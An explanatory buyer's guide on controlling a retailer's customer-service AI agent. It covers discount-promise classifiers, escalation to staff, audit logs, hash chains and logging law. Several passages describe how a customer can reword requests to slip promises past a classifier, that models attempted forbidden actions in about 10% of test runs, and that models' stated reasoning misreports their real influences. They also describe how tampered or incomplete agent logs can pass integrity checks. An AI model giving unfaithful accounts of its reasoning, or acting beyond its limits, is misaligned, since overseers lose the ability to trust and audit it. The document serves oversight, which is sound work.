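The classifier cuts the number of promises that reach customers from 500 to 25. It also blocks 1,990 replies that had nothing wrong with them, so only 19% of the blocked replies contain a promise. If *p* is the share of replies with a promise, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocked replies that deserved it is:

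*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This share depends heavily on *p*, so a vendor can make its product look better by testing it on a sample with many violations. If the same classifier is tested on 1,000 promises and 1,000 sound replies, the classifier blocks 950 promises and 20 sound replies, and the vendor can truthfully report that 98% of the blocked replies were violations. Overall accuracy is no more informative. On the retailer's 100,000 replies, the classifier is right 98% of the time, while a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.5% of the time. The retailer needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and an estimate of how often its own agent makes such promises.

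The classifier would raise false alarms even if the agent used a better model. If the agent made 50 unauthorised promises instead of 500, the classifier would miss two or three and still block about 2,000 acceptable replies.

The classifier prevents 475 unauthorised promises but raises 1,990 false alarms, so it is worth having if an unauthorised promise does the retailer more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is likely if the software responds to a block by having the model write another draft, which takes a few seconds. It is much less certain if a person reviews every blocked reply, because 2,465 replies at 30 seconds each would take more than 20 hours.

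Asking for another draft gives a promise another chance to get past the classifier. If the classifier misses 5% of promises and its misses are independent, a customer who gets the agent to draft the promise ten times has a 40% chance of receiving it at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The misses may not be independent, since a classifier that catches one wording will probably catch a near copy. But a determined customer will vary the wording and may find one that the classifier misses every time.

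The 95% is an estimate. If the vendor tested the classifier on 100 promises and it caught 95, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. For the retailer, that means about 10 to 55 promises could get through. The test promises also have to resemble real ones. A vendor that tests only on sentences such as "You'll get 20% off" will measure a higher rate than one that includes "The next one's on us".

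Buyers shouldn't assume detection rates will be high, since the models that judged text in studies by Kruthof and by Varshney and colleagues disagreed with one another or with human reviewers. Neither study tested discounts, which are easier to define than most of the rules in those studies, so a classifier made for Rule 2 could do considerably better. The retailer would need to see that classifier tested on replies from its own support chat.

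### Which statements to reduce to fixed text

A vendor can guarantee Rule 2 completely only if a person has approved everything customers read about discounts. Because a promise can appear in any sentence, the model could not write any text of its own and could only choose from approved replies. Few retailers would buy such an agent, so the practical choice is which statements to give fixed wording and which to let the model write, with a check on them.

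Fixed text suits statements that have a short list of correct answers and are expensive to get wrong, particularly if customers rely on them before spending money. For the retailer, those are:

- current prices and discounts
- deadlines and conditions for returns, and what the warranty covers
- customers' legal rights when goods are faulty
- what to do with a damaged appliance, such as unplugging it
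- confirmation of a refund, with the amount taken from the payment system's response

The last of these also prevents the agent from confirming a refund that the payment system declined. The model can still give advice on descaling a kettle in its own words, because there are many good ways to explain it and a clumsy answer does little harm.

Someone has to be responsible for each fixed text and update it when the policy changes. Air Canada's web page and chatbot gave different answers to the same question, and the retailer's returns page and agent could do the same if they drew on separate copies of the policy. Storing the text once for both to use avoids this.

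When an agent replies with fixed text, customers lose some of what makes it better than a web page. A woman who was given a kettle without a receipt might ask whether she can exchange it. A model could answer in a sentence, but instead she gets three paragraphs of returns policy and has to work out which one applies. If she asks again, she gets the same three paragraphs. People who read English with difficulty lose the simpler wording or translation that a model could produce, unless the retailer approves those versions too. A customer who has just described a bereavement may find the stock reply cold.

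The retailer can recover part of this by letting the model write the questions while the software supplies the answers. If the customer replies that the kettle was a gift and there is no receipt, the software sends the paragraph written for that case. The check on free text still has to run on the model's questions, because a question can also promise a discount, as in "Would you like your 20% off now or on your next order?"

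## What should a vendor show about escalation to a person?

Some conversations should go to a person, however well the retailer controls what the agent says. A refund over £100 needs a person's approval, and a customer with a scalded wrist needs someone who can take responsibility for helping her. A vendor's promise that its agent escalates when it should covers three things: what triggers the transfer, what happens to the conversation during the transfer, and whether someone is available to take over.

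### What sets off a transfer

| Trigger | What decides | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A refund would take the order past £100 | Code | The running total leaves out store credit |
| The customer fails an identity check | Code | The check is faulty, as Meta's was |
| A tool returns an error | Code | The software keeps retrying |
| Ten messages pass without a solution | Code | The customer gives up after six |
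| The customer presses "Talk to a person" | Code | She can't find the button |
| The customer asks for a person in her own words | A model | "Is anyone there?" gets a cheerful reply from the agent |
| The customer is distressed or hurt | A model | She plays it down |
| The problem is too complicated for the agent | A model | It looks like a simple one |
| The model is unsure of its answer | A model | It is confident and wrong |

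A vendor can demonstrate the triggers written in code by opening the settings and setting off each one during a trial. Amit RG (2026) argues in *“The AI decided” is not an answer* that the categories that always go to a person should be a list the buyer can read, edit and test, with a record of every change. RG, who founded the support software company Richpanel, warns buyers against leaving these categories to the vendor, because what a company must never automate is partly a legal question. The settings show only a description or a threshold for triggers that depend on a model, so the vendor also has to show error rates for those.

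Blocking an action doesn't automatically transfer the customer to a person. In the Skilder experiments, software refused any refund above $500, but Stettler and colleagues treated escalation to a person as something the model might or might not do. An agent could obey the retailer's £100 limit and still give a customer who asks for £130 nothing but repeated apologies. The code that holds the refund should also open the request for approval.

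Some systems combine code and judgement. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system where signals in the conversation can prompt a transfer, but fixed rules determine whether it happens, based on counts of earlier clarifications and requests for a person. This prevents one stray word from triggering a transfer. Depending on the settings, though, a customer might have to ask twice, so the retailer needs to know whether any rule can block a customer's request for a person.

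A model's uncertainty is the hardest trigger to set. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when language models hand decisions over, the agent escalates if its estimated chance of being right, *p*, falls below a threshold. Suppose a wrong action costs *c*ʷ and a person's time costs *c*ˡ. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*ʷ on average, so escalating is cheaper when:

*p* < 1 − *c*ˡ / *c*ʷ

If a person's time costs £4 and a wrong action costs £40, the agent should escalate when its confidence is below 90%. If a wrong action costs £4,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A single threshold for the whole agent would therefore escalate too many descaling questions or too few injury cases. The formula also needs an accurate *p*. According to the study, overconfident models act when they should escalate, underconfident ones escalate cases they could handle, and the pattern differs from model to model. If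 the vendor changes the model, the agent may therefore escalate more or less often at the same threshold.

### The two halves of Rule 3

Suppose a customer writes, "Kettle's cracked and it got my wrist, can I have my £80 back?" Recognising the injury takes judgement, but once something has flagged it, software can transfer the conversation without consulting the agent's model, start a timer, alert a second employee after 30 seconds and call a manager after 60. Code can enforce the one-minute limit in the sense that it measures the wait and takes a set action when the minute runs out, but whether an employee is free depends on staffing.

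The retailer and vendor also have to agree when the minute starts. Say the customer mentions her wrist at 14:00, but the agent misses it and asks for a photo. At 14:04 she writes that the burn is blistering, a classifier flags the message, and an employee joins 40 seconds later. If the clock starts at the flag, the recorded wait is 40 seconds. But Rule 3 counts from any mention of injury, so the employee was 3 minutes and 40 seconds late. Someone would have to read the conversation afterwards to notice.

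An "I've been hurt" button would let some customers skip the recognition step, but it wouldn't help those who mention the injury in passing.

### From the trigger to the person

When a conversation is flagged for escalation, software should immediately take away the agent's tools for refunds and account changes. Otherwise the agent might pay the £80 and close the case while an employee is still reading it. A payment already under way has to finish or stop, and the employee needs to know which. The agent can still send fixed text, such as advice to unplug the kettle. It should get its tools back only if an employee returns the conversation to it.

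*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the person should receive:

- the original request, word for word
- what the agent has done, what it tried without success and where things stand
- which trigger fired, and the evidence for it
- the saved state of the task, so that work can resume without starting again
- suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions

A model would probably write the summary, and it can leave out the wrist just as the agent did. So the employee should also see the customer's messages and the refund history, taken directly from the records.

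No employee is responsible for a conversation while it waits in a queue. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a design for people and agents who share work, addresses this problem at shift changes by reassigning one employee's tasks to another only after the recipient accepts them. The same rule would suit a transfer from an agent. CHAP also lets an agent ask an employee a quick question, with a default answer if nobody replies in time. That works for a question about which of two orders a customer wants to cancel. For a refund over £100, the default has to be no payment, so that a missing reply doesn't count as approval.

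*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a paper on hand-overs from agents to people, says the customer should be told that she is being transferred and why, and shouldn't have to repeat herself. It is safest for the software to send this notice as fixed text, and only after the staff queue has confirmed the request. Otherwise the agent could tell her that a colleague will take over when no one has been notified.

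At three in the morning, there may be no colleague available. The software can tell the customer so, send the safety advice, take her phone number and give a definite time for a call, which a named employee is responsible for making. This still breaks Rule 3, and a vendor's report shouldn't count the promised call as a transfer within one minute. If the retailer won't pay for night cover, it needs a rule it can meet without night staff.

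### Hand-overs that come too late

The best field evidence comes from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 experiment with 647 customer service workers. Alibaba randomly assigned some of them to supervise an AI agent that handled standard chats. A supervisor took over when monitoring software flagged a problem, or earlier if she thought it necessary. The researchers matched each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

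| Reason for the hand-over | Share of the agent's chats | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software found the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in early | 12.3% | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No hand-over | 35.0% | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

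Workers rescued chats that had failed for technical reasons, though those chats ran longer. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whom the software tended to hand over late in the chat. In those cases, workers sent fewer messages after taking over (8.9 on average, compared with about ten) and were less active in offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers put in less effort because they saw little chance of repairing the conversation.

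The study randomized which workers supervised the agent, but not which chats ended in which kind of hand-over. The software picked out customers who were already frustrated, whereas the matched chats included contented ones. That difference probably explains part of the 0.93 drop, so the case for earlier transfers is plausible but not proven. Alibaba's agent is also old now. Every chat already had a supervisor assigned, so a retailer whose customers have to queue for a person might see worse results.

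The chats the agent finished alone had much lower ratings too, although those customers didn't come back more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the agent's communication style. Customers may be unhappy even when a vendor reports few transfers.

### What to measure

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 conversations, of which 200 need a person.

| | Transferred | Not transferred | Total |
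|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a person | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Didn't need one | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All | 660 | 9,340 | 10,000 |

The agent correctly transferred 170 conversations and correctly kept 9,310, so the vendor can advertise 94.8% accuracy across all 10,000. But the agent failed to transfer 30 of the 200 conversations that needed a person, or 15%. An agent that never transferred anyone would miss all 200 and still be 98% accurate, because it would be right about the other 9,800.

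The retailer should instead ask for the missed cases by category. Suppose 120 of the 200 cases were refunds past the limit, 50 were serious complaints and 30 were injuries. Code catches all 120 refunds, but the agent misses 12 complaints and 18 injuries. The overall miss rate is still 15%, but the agent has missed 60% of the injuries. Including the easy cases that code catches can hide poor results on the cases that need judgement.

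Needless transfers also take up staff time. The 490 in the example are 5% of the conversations that didn't need a person but 74% of all transfers, and at five minutes each they take about 41 hours. A vendor may prefer to quote precision, the share of transfers that were justified, which is 26% in the example. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a triage agent for regulated businesses achieved more than 90% on both precision and recall (the share of necessary transfers that took place). As with the discount classifier, precision falls when few conversations need a person, so it could be much lower in a shop's chat, where most people are asking about deliveries.

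An average wait can hide a slow response. If nine injured customers wait 10 seconds each and the tenth waits eight minutes, the average is 57 seconds. Rule 3 therefore calls for the share of customers who reached a person within a minute, and the longest wait.

That figure has to include customers who gave up. If the vendor counts only those who reached an employee, it leaves out someone who closes the chat after six minutes in the queue, which improves the average. Other customers leave before they reach the queue. RG makes a similar point that customers caught in a loop of unhelpful answers don't show up in escalation figures, because no escalation took place.

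### How to find the cases the agent missed

The 30 missed cases are among the 9,340 conversations that stayed with the agent, about one in 311. Someone who reads 300 of those conversations at random has a 38% chance of finding none. That result would be consistent with as many as 93 missed cases at the 95% confidence level.

Reviewers can work more efficiently by starting with conversations likely to contain missed cases, such as those that ended abruptly, got a low rating, led to another contact within a week, or mention pain or a part of the body. Suppose 840 conversations fit these criteria and reading them all turns up 22 missed cases. Reviewers then read 500 at random from the remaining 8,500 and find one more, which represents about 17 in that group. The estimated total is about 39. This is rough, but the random sample can reveal kinds of missed case that nobody thought to search for.

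Reviewers also need to know what counts as a transfer. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into small automatic checks, uses one model to read the whole conversation and decide whether the customer needed a person, and another to read only the agent's last reply and decide whether it connected her with one. Telling her that a colleague will be in touch counts as a transfer, though giving her a phone number doesn't. A reviewer should therefore check the staff queue to see whether anyone received the request.

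Automatic graders can review some of the conversations. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, they agreed with people 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. People should therefore read the conversations where distress was the reason to escalate.

### How payment can reward missed cases

Some vendors charge for each conversation that their agent resolves, so the buyer's bill depends on how the vendor defines "resolved". Giga's *30 Questions to Ask Voice AI Vendors Before You Sign* distinguishes resolution, where the customer's problem is solved, from deflection, where the customer never reached an employee. Giga, which also sells agents, claims that most vendors' dashboards report deflection as resolution.

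Suppose the vendor in the example earns £1 for every conversation that no employee joins. It earns £9,340, including £30 for the cases the agent missed. If the agent never transferred anyone, the vendor would earn £10,000. Better detection of injuries would lower the vendor's income, and a button that is hard to find would raise it. A manager at the retailer has a similar incentive if their bonus depends on keeping 95% of conversations away from staff.

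Vendors are changing their prices, though it isn't always clear how. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* says in its summary that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a person finishes, but the article later says that Zendesk has counted these conversations separately since 18 May and charges for them "accordingly". The two statements could mean different bills, and only Zendesk's price list can show which is correct.

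RG also sees a risk on the buyer's side. He argues that if an agent costs more per resolution than the alternative, the buyer will be tempted to raise the agent's limits and loosen its approvals. He has a commercial interest in this argument, because his own company charges about $0.20 per conversation its AI resolves. A flat fee per conversation would remove the vendor's reward for missed transfers, but it would also give the vendor less reason to solve anything.

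Employees' pay can matter too. Alibaba paid its workers by volume for the kind of chat the agent could handle, apparently without the quality bonus they earned on other chats. That may be another reason they put little effort into helping frustrated customers.

### The escalation record

Many of these measures need a record that starts when a trigger fires. If the software creates one only when an employee takes over, the failures leave no trace. For each trigger, the retailer should be able to see:

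- the conversation, the order and the message or event that set it off
- the amount, error or classifier score, and the threshold in force at the time
- when the customer sent the message, when the trigger fired, when the request reached the queue and when an employee accepted it
- what the agent did in between, including any blocked tool calls
- what the software told the customer
- who took over, and what that person decided
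- if nobody took over, the reason: the customer left, no one was free, another rule overruled the trigger or the transfer failed

The last entry deserves its own regular report, because ten injury flags that another rule overruled would be more alarming than a hundred needless transfers. CHAP also categorizes each case an agent declines to handle by reason, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. If one category grows, the retailer may have a gap in its documents or a limit in the wrong place.

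### Rules on access to a person

California has gone furthest in requiring companies to offer customers access to a person. Since 1 January 2026, its Assembly Bill 578 has required food delivery platforms to provide that access when automation can't solve the problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. A broader law, Assembly Bill 1609, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers companies that serve Californians and have more than $500 million in annual US revenue, wherever they are based. During business hours, these companies must offer a simple way to ask for a person. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to schedule a call for a specific time within one business day of the request.

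National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access* explains that a company can miss the 15-minute limit without breaking the law if it has commercially reasonable standards designed for compliance. Penalties are up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, though customers may be able to rely on a breach in suits under California's unfair competition law. The state's Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push staff to rush one customer to reach the next.

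New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would set no time limit but would require more proof. Customers could reach a person in a single step, such as pressing a button, without giving a reason, as Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports. If nobody were free, the company would have to explain another way to get help. It would also have to keep records for three years of whether each automated conversation offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next. The rule was still a proposal on 26 November, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026).

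Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that human staff will solve much if they have to follow scripts or lack authority, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. His objection to the proposal applies to any retailer. If an employee can't approve a £130 refund, the customer still has no decision after talking to them.

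EU law gives customers no general right to reach a person in customer service. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that consumer law already prevents companies from making a chatbot their only contact channel, and that the planned Digital Fairness Act might go further. In the UK, data protection law entitles people to human intervention when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means, but a dispute over an £80 kettle would seldom qualify.

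## What must an audit log contain to prove what happened?

When a vendor offers "full logs", it may mean any of five different records, and most disputes need more than one of them.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What the customer and the agent wrote | Whether money moved, and what stopped it if it didn't |
| Model's trace | The text the model received and produced at each step, including retrieved passages | Why the model produced it, and whether a request took effect |
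| Tool calls | What the model requested and what each tool returned | Which rule allowed the request |
| Decisions of outside checks | Which rule allowed or blocked a request, and on what facts | Whether the facts were true, and any action that went round the check |
| Configuration history | Which instructions, documents, model and limits applied at a given time, and who changed them | What the agent did under them |

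RG warns that buyers often confuse the need to establish who did something, and on whose authority, with the need to reconstruct an answer months later. Reconstructing an answer requires the documents, instructions, tool results and model version used at the time, none of which a transcript contains. If the vendor's software overwrites a help article whenever someone edits it, nobody can later recover the version the model received.

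### A record of one refused refund

On 3 March, a customer writes that her £140 coffee machine leaks and that a manager has already agreed by phone to a full refund. The model requests the £140, and the retailer's refund service holds the request under Rule 1. A useful record would look something like the table below. It includes the writer of each entry because *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent without knowing who writes the records behind it.

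| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:07 | Refund service |
| Conversation and order | Chat 58121, order 207 | Vendor's software |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | Vendor's software |
| Configuration | Instructions version 31, returns policy version 12 | Vendor's software |
| Proposed action | Refund £140 to the original card | Refund service |
| Facts read | Refunds paid or pending on order 207: £0 (payment system). Unused approvals for this order and amount: none (approval system) | Refund service |
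| Rule | Rule 1, version 4: hold if the total would pass £100 without approval | Refund service |
| Decision | Hold and ask a person; ordinary code decided | Refund service |
| Result | No payment; approval request 88 opened | Refund service |
| Person | D. Mensah declined request 88 at 14:09:40 because the machine had not come back | Approval system |

The approval system adds Mensah's decision as a new entry with the same request number, and nobody edits the earlier entries. The escalation record should include how long the customer waited and what she read while waiting.

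*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents through signed permissions, also stores the result of each condition in a rule, so its log would show that the refund both exceeded the limit and lacked approval. A draft internet standard that Zhao reviews lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit records. These include the action but not the details that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum and still record a refund without its amount.

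In July, the customer complains that the retailer refused a refund its own manager had promised. An investigator can work through the record:

1. The proposed action shows that the model did request the full £140, so it was the refund service that stopped the payment.
2. The refund service found no approval. The investigator confirms this in the approval system's own log, since a faulty lookup would produce the same entry.
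3. Version 4 of Rule 1, applied to the recorded facts, gives the same decision: £0 plus £140 is more than £100.
4. The payment system shows no refund on order 207, which matches the recorded result.
5. The configuration history shows that someone added "be generous with unhappy customers" to the instructions on 2 March. Held requests doubled that week, so the new sentence is a likely cause and worth testing.

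None of this settles whether a manager made the promise on the phone. The investigator would need the call recording for that.

### Two histories with the same transcript

With only the transcript, the investigator would read the customer's story and the agent's reply that it couldn't refund £140 and had asked a colleague. At least two histories fit that transcript: the model requested the refund and code blocked it, or the model declined by itself and the limit might not have been running. Zhao proves that if two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, no sound method can settle the claim from those records.

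The difference matters because in the second history, nothing protects against the next customer, who may be more persuasive. It is also why RG tells buyers to ask for a log of rejected actions. Models attempted something forbidden in about 10% of the FORGE runs, so a busy month with no rejected refunds could mean the model behaved unusually well or the check was turned off.

The log should record whether a limit in code or a second model blocked the action and, if the model was a classifier, its score and the threshold. An entry that reads "blocked by policy" isn't enough, because it could describe either kind of block.

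### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and some vendors include this text in their logs. In the coffee machine case, it might read, "The customer qualifies for a full refund under the returns policy." The log would prove that the model wrote this sentence, but the customer's story about the manager could still have led to the request.

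Researchers test such explanations by planting a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and asked models to justify their choice. The models usually chose the hinted answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

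Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers examined a model's internal calculations. They found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of memorised lookup for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation, though plausible, didn't match how the model had calculated it.

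There are reasons not to dismiss stated reasoning altogether. Those models are old now, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that planted-answer tests can overstate the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises several studies in which models trained to reason at length gave more faithful accounts than other models, though their accounts were still far from perfect. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do the task. The same paper cites 2026 research in which models often kept writing reasoning long after settling on an answer.

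I would trust the agent's stated reasoning more when it adds up five partial refunds, which may well require written steps, than when it believes a customer's story about a manager, which probably doesn't. Barez and colleagues still favour keeping the reasoning text for communication and monitoring. The retailer can use it to find things to investigate, such as whether the agent misread a clause in the returns policy.

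### What a replay can and can't reproduce

To test whether the story about the manager affected the model's request, an investigator can rerun the conversation many times with and without that sentence. If the model requests £140 in 60% of runs with the sentence and 5% without it, the sentence probably mattered. This is better evidence than the model's own account, although it shows a tendency rather than the cause of one request in March.

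Such a test depends on recreating the original conditions, which is often impossible by July. The developer may have retired the model, or the returns policy may have changed. The order system will return current data, including any changes to order 207 since the chat. The replay should therefore use the recorded tool results, with the real tools disconnected so that it doesn't make any payments.

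The model's output can vary even when every input is preserved, so failing to reproduce an error proves little. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 replays (0.95²⁰). Replaying the refund service is more informative, because if it reaches a different decision when given the recorded facts and version 4 of Rule 1, that points to a bug or a false record.

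### How to detect later edits

The investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since March. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. Software computes a digest of each record, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and includes the previous record's digest in the calculation. If *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and *H* is the function that computes digests:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

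If someone changes £140 to £90 in record 500, that record's digest no longer matches the one included in record 501, so a simple program can find the mismatch.

But whoever controls the whole log can change a record and recompute every later digest, leaving no break in the chain. Someone else must therefore hold a copy of the latest digest. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, lets operators store that copy in an outside system that accepts additions but not changes. If the vendor then rewrites record 500, the recomputed chain will not contain the digest the retailer saved. The vendor can still change records written since the last copy without being detected, so copying the digest hourly leaves up to an hour of records unprotected.

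The copy should include the number of records. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that view a shared screen, uses a check that accepts an empty log or one missing its final records, because neither contains a broken link. *aiAuthZ* numbers its records, so if the saved number is 5,000 and the log now ends at 4,990, an auditor can tell that records are missing.

A vendor may instead promise an append-only log, which accepts new records but no changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs such a log, others must still trust the operator. The same problem could arise with the retailer in a dispute with a customer, since the retailer also has an interest in the outcome. The digest would be more convincing if an independent timestamping service held it, rather than either company.

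### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects what the software wrote, even if it wrote something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent. They then made aider omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, even though the records looked orderly. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

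Carefully reviewing a log is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records and gave both the original and altered versions to AI models, in separate sessions. One model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Another detected 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the genuine ones. A majority vote of three people detected 37% of the altered records. The models couldn't reliably tell whether a record was genuine, but they often identified what had gone wrong in a run, so a vendor's AI log reviewer may still be useful.

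A second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept their own log of what passed between the agent's software and the model, the processes the software started and the files it changed. Ordinary code then checked each log for events missing from the other. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about added or changed material, and its 15 reports of missing material in unaltered records correctly identified gaps in SWE-agent's own logs. These were coding agents on short tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to customer service.

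### Matching the log with the payment ledger

For refunds, the retailer already has a second record that the vendor doesn't write, its payment provider's ledger. Suppose the agent's log for March contains 1,204 completed refunds and the ledger contains 1,207 from the agent's account. Zhao describes a similar mismatch in emails and gives three possible explanations: the agent acted by a route its log doesn't cover, the log lost entries, or a person used the same account. Giving the agent an account that nobody else uses rules out the last explanation.

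The comparison also has to run from the log to the ledger, because a refund that appears only in the log may be a payment that failed after the agent told the customer it had succeeded. Each refund needs the same reference number in both systems, because matching by amount alone would confuse two £60 refunds made on the same morning.

The retailer can even check Rule 1 without the agent's log. It adds up the refunds on each order in the ledger, picks out orders with more than £100 refunded and checks the approval system for an approval of each one. In Zhao's scheme, one such order without an approval *contradicts* the claim that Rule 1 held in March, as long as the approval log is complete. Evidence *supports* the claim only if it covers every refund. If a storage fault has destroyed a day of approvals, the claim is *undecidable* for that day's refunds, and it would be wrong to count them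 as breaches.

Zhao proves that digests and signatures can't show that nothing is missing from a log if the company under audit could have left out an event before sealing the record. *Mandato* appears to disagree, claiming that an auditor can verify a chained log's completeness without trusting the operator. That claim is reasonable for decisions that *Mandato*'s own checkpoint made and sealed, but it can't cover a refund that never reached the checkpoint, so the ledger is still necessary.

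The ledger also has gaps. It doesn't record refused requests or a promise of 20% off. Store credit and free replacements may be in other systems, which the retailer has to compare separately. The model developer may have a second copy of what the agent wrote. Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them exactly matched the researchers' own log. A retailer could get such copies only through the vendor, and only if the developer had kept them.

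### Keeping logs and deleting them

RG warns that vendors often keep audit logs for less time than they keep conversations, and seldom mention it. Customers can commonly dispute card payments for more than 120 days, so a log kept for 30 days would be gone before many disputes began. It would also have been gone before the coffee machine complaint, which arrived after four months.

The retailer should also receive regular machine-readable exports of the log. Flux Point Studios, a vendor, points out that a system can outlast the contract with the company that logs it. Waiting until the contract ends to request the records is risky, especially if the two companies are in dispute by then. Each export should include the text of old instructions and policies, because a log entry that cites "returns policy version 12" is little use if the retailer can no longer read version 12. It should also include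 the digests, which are needed to check the chain.

Under data protection law, however, companies shouldn't keep personal data longer than they need it. A chat about a scalded wrist contains health information. The customer may ask the retailer to delete it, but deleting a record breaks the chain.

*aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing each record's digest from the decision and a digest of that content. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still passes its check, and the log still shows that a decision took place and what the outcome was, but nobody can then establish what the customer wrote about her wrist.

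A digest doesn't always hide the data it replaces. Someone who suspects a digest stands for a phone number can compute the digest of every possible number until one matches. Mixing a secret random value into the calculation prevents this, and deleting that value later makes the digest useless for identifying anyone.

The retailer can reduce the conflict by deleting transcripts after, say, a year and keeping refund records for longer, with only the order number, amounts, rule version and approver. The refund records need a time limit too, because an order number can still identify a customer while the order system holds her name. RG adds that a deletion request must also cover copies of the conversation in search indexes and test sets, which routine deletion often misses.

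### When the law requires logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out. Companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Companies that use the systems have a similar six-month duty, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*.

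These duties haven't started yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples.

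An agent that answers questions about kettles and issues refunds for them isn't in either group, so Article 12 doesn't apply to it, even if the retailer sells to customers in the EU. The Act does require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious, but this duty, which RG notes has applied since 2 August 2026, doesn't require a log of refunds.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves open much of what a log must contain. It doesn't specify which data to record, according to aai-institute's *Record-keeping*. Zhao reports that two technical standards on logging were still in their final stages in September 2026. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors isn't enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confusion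 about who was responsible for what. So a vendor that advertises "Article 12 compliant logs" to a kettle retailer is citing a duty that doesn't apply to the agent and, even if it did, wouldn't settle what the log must contain.

Financial firms face stricter record-keeping rules, though fewer of these are specific to AI than some vendors suggest. *GenAI*, a chapter in the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, explains that existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It also lists practices that firms "may want to consider", including storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used, and tracking an agent's actions and decisions. Archive Intel, which writes about compliance records, stresses that the passage on prompts creates no new duty.

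According to *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), by the law firm Duane Morris, regulators haven't decided whether exchanges with an AI are records under Rule 17a-4, the US rule on what brokers must keep. But legal advisers are already telling firms to treat prompts and outputs as business records.

A change in what the agent does could bring it within the AI Act's logging rules, even if the vendor, model and chat window stay the same. National Law Review lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. If the retailer began offering instalment plans and let the agent assess which EU customers could afford them, it would need to find out before the December 2027 date whether Article 12 applied.

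## What should a buyer ask, and how can the answers be tested?

A salesperson can give a reassuring answer to almost any question about rules, escalation or logs. The retailer will learn more if it decides beforehand what evidence would settle each question and then asks to see it.

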